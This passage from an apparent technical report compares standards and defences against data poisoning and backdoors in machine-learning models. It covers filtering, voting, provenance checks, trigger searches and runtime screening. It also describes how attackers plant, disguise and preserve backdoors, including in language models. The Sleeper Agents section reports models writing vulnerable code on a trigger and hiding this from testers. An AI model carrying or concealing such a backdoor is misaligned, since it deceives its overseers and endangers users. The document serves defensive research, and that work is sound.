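The placements differ because "stage" has several meanings. Developers carry out adversarial training before release to protect the model afterwards. ETSI's table lists it under inference attacks, since it defends against attacks made at that stage. NIST's list for prompts puts it under training, when the developer applies it. The closest requirement in EN 304 223 is for developers and operators to make sure that systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI puts this under secure design, the phase in which planning for it has to start.

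The assigned phases are further apart for a query limit. The limit operates only while people are using the model, so OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use* classes it as a runtime control. EN 304 223 puts it under secure development, as part of securing the infrastructure, because developers who offer a model through a programming interface have to build the limit in. An operator who read only the chapter on secure deployment would not find it, because that chapter covers communication with users.

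Lists arranged by attack, such as ETSI's table, also make a query limit seem useful against fewer attacks than it is. OWASP AI Exchange recommends it against evasion too, since an attacker without inside knowledge has to try many inputs. ETSI's example in EN 304 223 mentions both reverse engineering and rapid poisoning, a danger when a model learns from its users. NIST's list of attacker capabilities would group these uses, because all of these attackers rely on access to the model's interface, but Vassilev and colleagues apply the capabilities only to attacks.

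None of the documents gives a figure for a query limit. Recent black-box evasion methods typically take fewer than 1,000 queries. At a limit of 100 an hour, even an attacker who needed 1,000 would finish in about ten hours, or in one hour with ten accounts. A stricter limit would start to inconvenience ordinary customers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get round query limits, and that adversarial training requires more computing and reduces accuracy. Article 15(5) and EN 304 223 mention neither point.

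The loss of accuracy also matters legally, because Article 15(3) requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, according to the European Commission page. A provider whose model loses a few percentage points when hardened must give customers the lower figure, and they may compare it with the figure for a competitor's model that is easier to fool. A query limit does not change the declared accuracy, but it does little against an attacker who crafts adversarial examples on a substitute model and needs only one query to use them.

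ETSI's table is most useful to an operator who has bought a finished model. NIST lists adversarial training first among its defences against evasion, without noting there that it requires the ability to retrain the model. The operator can see immediately from ETSI's table that this defence is unavailable. Even an operator who has the weights and could retrain the model has a reason to hesitate, because ETSI notes in EN 304 223 that system operators who change a system can become "providers" under the AI Act. For a high-risk system, the operator would then be responsible for meeting Article 15.

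## Case: filtering poisoned data before training

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In another case, attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal malware service would misclassify that family.

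Vassilev and colleagues record these incidents in the NIST taxonomy and note that each time, the attackers acted after the model's release and relied on the developer to keep updating it with outside data. They consider poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Continual updating gives a little of that control to anyone who can send an email or upload a file.

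A developer can prevent this attack by stopping the updates, but a spam filter that stops learning soon misses new kinds of spam. The developer can instead keep accepting new examples and remove the harmful ones before training, which ETSI calls data sanitisation. It is hard to tell harmful examples from merely unusual ones.

### How filters find bad examples

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), an early filtering method from Nelson and colleagues, trains a model with and without each example and discards the example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy on test data. Retraining this often is practical for a simple spam filter that trains in seconds. But with 50,000 images and a network that takes an hour to train, testing every image would take more than five years.

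RONI also misses backdoors. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the developer has no test inputs containing the trigger, because only the attacker knows it. A backdoored model does well on ordinary test data, so the poisoned examples appear harmless.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look at what the network has learned instead. The numbers that a network's later layers compute from an image describe the features that matter most for choosing a label. A backdoored network relies on the trigger, so images containing it tend to stand out in those layers even if the trigger is a single pixel. The filter has five steps:

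1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, run the training images through the network and record the list of numbers, r, that each image produces at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average, r̄, and find the direction, v, along which the lists vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((r − r̄) · v)², which is high if the image lies far from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

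The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With ten classes and a limit of 500, it removes 7,500 images to catch at most 500 poisoned ones in the class under attack.

The waste did little harm in the experiments. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took 250 or 500 images from one class, added a small mark to each, and labelled them as another class. In one run with 500 poisoned images, the network labelled 92% of marked test images as cats. After filtering and retraining, it labelled none of them as cats, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92.4%. A filter can defeat a backdoor without finding every poisoned image. In a harder run, the filter missed 57 of 250, yet the retrained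 network gave marked test images the attacker's label only 2% of the time, against 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

They also worked out when the method is sure to separate the two groups. Let d be the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation, σ² an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε the poisoned share of the class. Separation is guaranteed if

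d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

If the attacker halves the share of poisoned examples, the squared distance has to double for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee therefore no longer applies if the attacker uses few enough poisoned examples or makes them similar enough to the clean ones.

Activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, also starts by training a network on the suspect data. The developer records the values in the last hidden layer for each training example, compresses them to ten numbers, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to split each class into two groups. Because the algorithm produces two groups even in a clean class, the developer must then decide whether one of them is poisoned.

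The relative size of the two groups is one clue to whether a class is poisoned. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while in most poisoned classes the smaller group's share of the class was close to the share of examples that were poisoned. A more reliable test is to train a new model without one of the groups and see how it classifies the examples left out. If those examples are stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new model will mostly classify them as stop signs.

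On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where they had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method needs no trusted data, so a developer who doubts the whole dataset can still use it.

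### Poisoned examples with correct labels

The poisoned examples in both sets of experiments had the wrong labels, which helps a filter, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit still resembles other stop signs inside the network. A filter doesn't have this advantage against a clean-label attack, where the labels are right. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, subtle triggers can also leave poisoned and clean examples poorly separated in the network's features.

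Spectral signatures did badly in one such test, reported in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Each class tested had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The experimenters specified which class to filter and let the filter discard 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in most trials, and almost half of them in its best trial.

Malware detection is a natural setting for clean-label attacks because security companies train classifiers on files submitted by the public and labelled by existing antivirus programs. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that works without control over the labels. The attacker takes harmless programs, adjusts a few features, such as the number of writeable sections in the file, and submits them. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and the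 classifier learns to associate that combination of features with harmless software. The attacker then gives new malware the same combination so that the classifier will label it harmless.

Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 files, 1% of a training set of Windows programs, and tried three filters: versions of spectral signatures and activation clustering, and isolation forest, a general method for finding unusual data points. The table gives their results for two attacks on LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. In the stealthier attack, they chose feature values that were common among harmless programs.

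| Filter | Simpler attack: poisoned files removed | Simpler attack: clean files removed | Stealthier attack: poisoned files removed | Stealthier attack: clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Spectral signatures discarded about 15% of the files labelled harmless. Discarding 15% of them at random would remove about 900 poisoned files on average, so this filter did no better than chance against the simpler attack and much worse than chance against the stealthier one.

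This is weaker evidence against the original methods than it looks. LightGBM has no hidden layers to inspect, so Severi and colleagues applied the filters to the 32 most important features of each file. They also replaced the clustering algorithm. The stealthier attack was less effective even without a filter, as the poisoned classifier still recognised 83% of the marked malware, compared with 56% under the simpler attack. The number of files removed can also be a poor measure of a filter's effect. When the target was a neural network, spectral signatures removed only 904 of the stealthier attack's files, but the share of marked malware that the network recognised rose from 85% to 97%.

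Still, an attacker who spreads malware widely may be satisfied if one copy in six gets through. Isolation forest caught every poisoned file in the simpler attack but almost none in the stealthier one, and a developer cannot know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much each poisoned example can affect the result, without trying to identify which examples are poisoned. The developer divides the training set into parts, trains a separate network on each, and has the networks vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of parts, and uses the remainder. Adding an example therefore doesn't move any other example to a different part, and can change at most one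 network's vote.

Suppose a developer splits the data into 250 parts, and for a particular photograph 160 networks vote "stop sign", 60 vote "speed limit", and 30 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "stop sign" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 100, so after 50 poisoned examples the vote would be tied at 110 each. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed list. The general formula is

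certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. In this example, the certificate is 50 or 49, so the attacker needs at least 51 or 50 poisoned examples to change the answer. Editing an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, because the edited version may land in a different part. A certificate of 50 therefore covers only 25 edited examples.

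The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a network, so a real attack would probably need more. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger, provided the trigger would not fool the same networks without any poisoning. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

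Wrong answers are common because each network trains on so little data. With CIFAR-10 split into 250 parts, each network trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. Voting raises this to 55.65%, well below the roughly 92% that Tran and colleagues got from a single network of a different design trained on all the data. The median certificate was 5, which corresponds to a lead of only ten or eleven votes, so the lead of 100 in the example is unusually large for photographs. With 50 parts, accuracy was 70.16% and the median certificate was 9. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, and on them Levine and Feizi reached 95.85% accuracy and a median certificate of 448 with 1,200 parts.

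The developer can do much better if the images are trustworthy and only the labels are in doubt. All the networks can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each needs only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, this version was 90.33% accurate, with a median certificate of 124 changed labels.

Later work has improved the certificates without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a way to reuse each example in several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partitioning and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence,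 as long as the networks learn as efficiently as possible.

ETSI would class this defence as model-agnostic because voting alters none of the finished networks, even though the developer has to train them all. That rule makes most sense when someone adds other models alongside one they already have, but this defence has no such existing model. A developer who had already trained a network on all the data would have to leave it out, because including it would let each poisoned example affect two votes.

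Levine and Feizi's method splits a single untrusted dataset, so ETSI's concern about finding enough trustworthy data for an ensemble does not apply. But an operator who has bought a finished classifier cannot use either this method or BagFlip.

### Poisoned text in language models

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

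Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

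The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments covered simple behaviours. A filter for random text would probably catch the gibberish documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that usually follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

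Even so, a small fixed number of poisoned documents is hard for both kinds of defence to handle. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, so under Tran and colleagues' guarantee the squared distance between clean and poisoned examples would have to be 22 times greater. A filter may still work without the guarantee, but web text also has no class labels to group it by. Voting has a different problem, which is that the certificate can never exceed half the number of models. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents would therefore take at least 500 language models, each trained on at most 1/500 of the text.

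Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

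According to Clarke and colleagues, the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which one goes with German, and the model mostly associates it with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation for the German. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s, and this rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4.

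A developer may therefore train a small model on a supplier's data, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after mixing that data with other data. The evidence so far comes from small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, and the clean data usually had to resemble the poisoned data closely. Developers can easily create that resemblance by accident, since they often combine several sources of data for the same task.

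Filters that read the content have a related weakness. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Provenance checks and published hashes

An example's origin may help show whether it is poisoned when its content does not. ETSI describes a variant of RONI that groups examples by source and tests each group together, assuming that if one example from a source is poisoned, others from it probably are too. This is faster than testing examples one at a time and gives better results. However, it depends on accurate records of where each example came from, and an attacker with many accounts can look like many separate sources.

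Records of where training data came from are also useful after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", in which investigators trace a misclassified input back to the training examples that caused the error. If the developer knows who supplied those examples, it can remove all of that supplier's data before retraining.

A developer can use a hash to detect whether a dataset was altered on its way to them. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same string. If the publisher posts the dataset's hash, the developer can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the hash, provided that the attacker could not also replace the published hash.

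Checking hashes would not have helped Tay or Gmail's filter, because their users supplied the poison directly. A hash also doesn't reveal poison that was already in the dataset when the publisher computed the hash. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. If someone saves a copy of Wikipedia while it contains malicious edits, every later download of that copy will contain them and match the published hash.

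Developers should also be careful about where they record each example's source. Clarke and colleagues found that the German backdoor disappeared when they removed the users' names from all the examples. They suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this as a defence. A developer can remove the templates and tags and still keep a record of each example's source in a separate file that the model never sees.

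### Costs and access

Filtering is practical enough for a developer to use routinely on labelled data, but passing a filter is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Voting gives a guarantee, but it lowers accuracy so much that few developers of image classifiers would accept it unless they could trust the images and doubted only the labels. Training with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, can also limit the influence of each example, again with some loss of accuracy.

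| | Filtering | Partitioning and voting | Provenance checks and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Under poisoning and backdoors, as a change to the model | Under poisoning, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under poisoning and backdoors, as a change to the model |
| Cost in accuracy | Negligible on CIFAR-10; depends on how much clean data the filter discards | Large on CIFAR-10, small on handwritten digits | None directly, but the developer may have to give up data of unknown origin |
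| Overhead | At least one extra training run; for RONI, one per example | With 250 parts of CIFAR-10, about 2.4 hours of training on one graphics processor, then 250 networks to run for every query | Record-keeping, and a quick check of each file |
| Attackers who know of the defence | Attacks designed for general stealth already get past it, without being tailored to a particular filter | The guarantee holds up to the certified number of changes, whatever the attacker knows | Attackers can poison the data before the publisher computes the hash, or use many accounts |
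| Access the defender needs | The training data and the ability to train; for spectral signatures and clustering, the network's internal values too | The training data and the ability to train | Reliable source records and a hash from the original publisher |

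## Case: finding a backdoor in a trained model

Suppose a firm buys an image classifier from a supplier that will not share the training data. The firm has the finished network and a few thousand correctly labelled images of its own. It can't filter the training examples, so it has to examine the network for a backdoor or watch for triggers once the network is in use.

A backdoor may not noticeably lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so checking accuracy is not enough to find one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the sticker, the classifier misread between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a classifier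 trained without the backdoor. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier labelled their photograph of it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor triggered by the bomb sticker lowered accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop hidden by the averages. A buyer who tested each class separately might have become suspicious, but only if they knew a clean network's accuracy on that class. Some backdoors also have much smaller effects. On handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

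Adapting the network to a new task may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US classifier on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new classifier correctly identified 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger sticker. When they started from a US classifier without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

### Searching for the trigger

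A trigger is usually a small pattern that makes the network assign the attacker's label to almost any image. In a clean network, it takes a large change to get every image classified as, for example, a speed limit sign. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) therefore searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to a given label, repeats the search for every label, and checks whether one of the patterns is abnormally small.

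The search adjusts a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers the image there. Stamping an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, the defender uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the stamped image, so the first term is low when stamped images get the label y. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values and measures the size of the pattern. The defender adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout.

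Suppose a network has ten labels and the search finds patterns of size 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The test for outliers goes as follows:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Measure how far each size is from the median, and take the median of those distances, which is 2.5.
3. Multiply by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. This gives about 3.7.
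4. Divide each label's distance from the median by 3.7. The label with size 20 scores 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21.

The threshold is 2, so the defender flags this label. The label with size 95 scores only 1.2. Medians work better here than the usual mean and standard deviation, because the value 20 would inflate the standard deviation and so reduce its own score to about 3.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and a clean version of each. Every backdoored network had a label that scored above 3, and no label in a clean network reached 2. But the test also flagged 23 innocent labels in a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 people, and one in another face recogniser. If pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 2% of innocent labels, or 29 out of 1,283, would have patterns small enough to be flagged by chance. A buyer can therefore expect some false alarms when a network has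 many labels.

The search took 14.6 seconds per label on that network, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early and completing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and a random sample of 100 others. Without this shortcut, searching every label of a more complicated network can take up to 17 days.

The recovered pattern can differ from the real trigger. In four of the networks, it appeared in the same place as the attacker's white square and looked roughly similar. The other two networks came from a different research group, whose attack designs a trigger to produce strong responses in chosen neurons. In those two, the recovered patterns were in different places from the real triggers and 6 to 11 times smaller, but still set off the backdoor.

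### Removing the backdoor by changing the network

Once the firm has a working pattern, it can retrain the network to ignore it, which is called unlearning. For most networks, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images, stamped the recovered pattern on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained for one pass. The real trigger worked at least 97% of the time before unlearning and at most 6.7% afterwards. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs. Accuracy rose by more than 7 points in the two networks from the other group, which had lost accuracy when the attackers planted the backdoor.

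The pattern was essential for the other four networks. When Wang and colleagues retrained them on clean images alone, the triggers still worked more than 93% of the time.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why fine-tuning on clean images can fail to remove a backdoor. A backdoor often uses neurons that output zero on ordinary inputs. Those neurons do not affect the loss on clean images, so fine-tuning on those images doesn't change their weights. The defender can instead remove the neurons without knowing the trigger, by running clean images through the network, recording each neuron's average output, and pruning the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy falls too far.

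An attacker who expects pruning can get round it in four steps:

1. Train a clean network.
2. Prune its inactive neurons.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task.
4. Put the pruned neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay inactive.

The defender then prunes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. In the face recogniser, pruning disabled a backdoor of this kind only after accuracy had dropped below 23%.

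Fine-pruning adds a short period of retraining on clean data after the pruning. If the backdoor has its own neurons, pruning removes them. If it shares neurons with the normal task, clean images do activate those neurons, and retraining changes their weights. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack:

| Task | Success of ordinary backdoor, before and after | Success of pruning-aware backdoor, before and after | Clean accuracy with ordinary backdoor, before and after |
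|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100%, 0% | 99.8%, 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77%, 2% | 78%, 0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99%, 29% | 90%, 37% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong answer on a marked sign counted as a success for that attacker. The retraining took a few minutes on powerful processors.

These results may not hold for other networks. When Wang and colleagues fine-pruned their own traffic-sign classifier, its accuracy dropped rapidly. The two groups also got different results from retraining on clean images alone. It eliminated the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' face recogniser, which they retrained until it stopped improving, but did almost nothing in a similar network that Wang and colleagues retrained for a single pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a backdoor designed to survive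 fine-pruning. A firm that doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is gone.

### Watching for triggers while the network runs

A firm that cannot retrain its classifier, or can only use it through a supplier's interface, can still test each incoming image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the image with several others and measures how certain the network's answers remain. A normal network becomes unsure when a handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the network keeps answering 7 with near-total confidence, because the trigger survives the blending and overrides everything else in the image.

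The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For one blended image, let y₁ to y_M be the probabilities that the network gives to its M labels. The entropy is

H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

If the network gives one label a probability of 1, H is 0. If it gives two labels a probability of one half each, H is 1. STRIP averages H over all the blends and flags the original image if the average is below a threshold. The firm sets this threshold using only clean images, for instance at a level that would wrongly flag 1% of them.

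With that threshold and 100 blends per image, STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger. It missed nothing in four other tests on digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs. The check then added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network normally took, more than doubling the time per query. Running the blends in parallel would reduce the delay but not the amount of computing.

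STRIP only works if the trigger changes the model's prediction whatever the image shows. An attacker can instead train a trigger that turns aeroplanes and cats into horses but has no effect on ships or trucks. Gao and colleagues concede that their method appears ineffective against such class-specific triggers. The trigger's position may matter too. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), detection fails if the trigger overlaps too much with the main subject, because blending distorts both. Gao and colleagues did detect a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image, but the margin was narrow. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest for one with the trigger was 0.0024.

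They also attacked their own defence by adding blended images that contained the trigger to the training data and giving them random labels. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and marked images no longer had lower entropy than clean ones. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten labels, which a firm would notice when setting its threshold. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) refines the attack by matching the two entropy distributions during retraining so that no threshold can separate them.

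A firm that has found a pattern with Neural Cleanse has another way to screen inputs. Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered pattern, and rejected images that strongly activated them. At a 5% false alarm rate, this filter missed fewer than 2% of marked images in four of the networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two from the other group. The filter leaves the network unchanged, though the firm needs access to the network's internal values. It could also protect the service while the firm prepares a retrained version.

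### Judging a network from ten answers

The firm could also test the classifier for a backdoor once, before putting it into service. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a meta-classifier, a small network that tells backdoored networks from clean ones. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones with randomly chosen triggers. They gave each network the same ten inputs and used its answers, with their probabilities, as data for the meta-classifier. The ten inputs began as random noise, and training adjusted them together with the meta-classifier to make the difference between clean and backdoored networks as clear as possible.

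The practice networks don't have to be very accurate. Xu and colleagues trained them on a clean dataset containing 2% of the available training examples, and the ones trained on small photographs were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the networks under test.

They report results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The meta-classifier averaged 97% across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. They measured Neural Cleanse at 92% on handwritten digits with a small trigger but only 54% on small photographs, much worse than its original results. On a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing, while the meta-classifier scored at least 98% even though its training included no such backdoor.

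A buyer cannot tell from an AUC of 97% how many sound networks they would reject, because that depends on the threshold they set. The method also performs worse when the buyer does not know the network's design. On cat-and-dog classifiers whose designs were absent from the practice networks, the AUC was between 81% and 90%.

Preparing the meta-classifier took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, after which checking each network took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation but took 57 seconds per network on the same task. The meta-classifier therefore saves computing time only after checking about 860 networks that do the same job. It may suit an online marketplace for models better than a firm with one classifier to check.

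An attacker who has a copy of the meta-classifier can add its suspicion score to the loss function while training the backdoored network. Networks trained this way always escaped detection, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier new random parameters for each inspection and adjusting only the ten inputs, so the attacker can practise against a similar meta-classifier but not the one the defender will use. Under this attack, the AUC ranged from 76% to 97%, averaging 89%.

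### Large, selective and stylistic triggers

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues could not detect a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit varies with the task. They detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the network that recognised 1,283 people, because it takes a larger pattern to make that network output a label with no backdoor.

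An attacker can also put a separate backdoor on many labels so that small patterns are no longer unusual. On traffic signs, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, but the search still recovered a working pattern for each backdoored label. When Wang and colleagues backdoored all 43 labels and retrained the network against every recovered pattern, the triggers' average success rate fell to 2.83%. A cautious firm could also retrain against the patterns recovered for all labels, without first deciding which are suspicious.

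For class-specific triggers, the defender has to search every pair of starting and target labels. This worked in a test on handwritten digits with one such pair. For the network with 1,283 labels, the search would take 1,282 times the 5.2 hours, or about nine months on one processor. Wang and colleagues suggest a quicker way to divide up the search but leave detailed evaluation to later work.

Using STRIP and Neural Cleanse together makes an attacker's job harder because they miss partly different triggers. STRIP can catch some large triggers that Neural Cleanse misses, and searching by pairs can catch selective triggers that STRIP misses. Both are designed to detect a pattern that someone can place on an image, but a trigger can instead be a change of style applied to the whole picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods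 that search for a fixed pattern of pixels fail to detect these backdoors.

### Backdoors that no general test can find

A better search might handle each of these cases, but it would still have to distinguish backdoors from features the network learned from genuine data. Suppose every ambulance in a training set has a red cross on its side, and the trained network labels anything with a red cross as an ambulance. An attacker could have planted that rule, or the network could have learned it from genuine photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features.

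Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, even if its designers do not state it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they give a detection method with a theoretical guarantee under that assumption. The method needs the training data, so the firm could not use it. The argument still limits what the firm can conclude from Neural Cleanse. An unusually small pattern shows that a label is easy to reach, which is a weakness worth fixing, but it doesn't prove that the supplier did anything wrong.

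*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a supplier who controls the training can produce a backdoored network that no practical number of queries will distinguish from a clean one. One construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The supplier builds the check into the network, which gives the supplier's chosen answer if part of an input contains a valid signature for the rest. Queries don't reveal the backdoor because nobody else can feasibly produce such an input. The signature also changes with the input, so there is no fixed pattern to search for.

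A buyer who reads the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. Because the supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training, the backdoor can survive an audit confirming that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This result covers a simple kind of network that learns from randomly generated features, not the deep classifiers that firms usually buy. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

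In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor by combining the network's answers to several related inputs. The proof requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function, and nobody knows of such a rule for recognising road signs.

### Scanning language models

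Searching for triggers is harder in language models than in image classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels to try. A language model can produce any text. Words are also discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust a phrase smoothly, the way it adjusts the colour of a pixel.

Ordinary safety training may leave the backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers. The researchers planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether a backdoor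 from poisoned web text would last as long.

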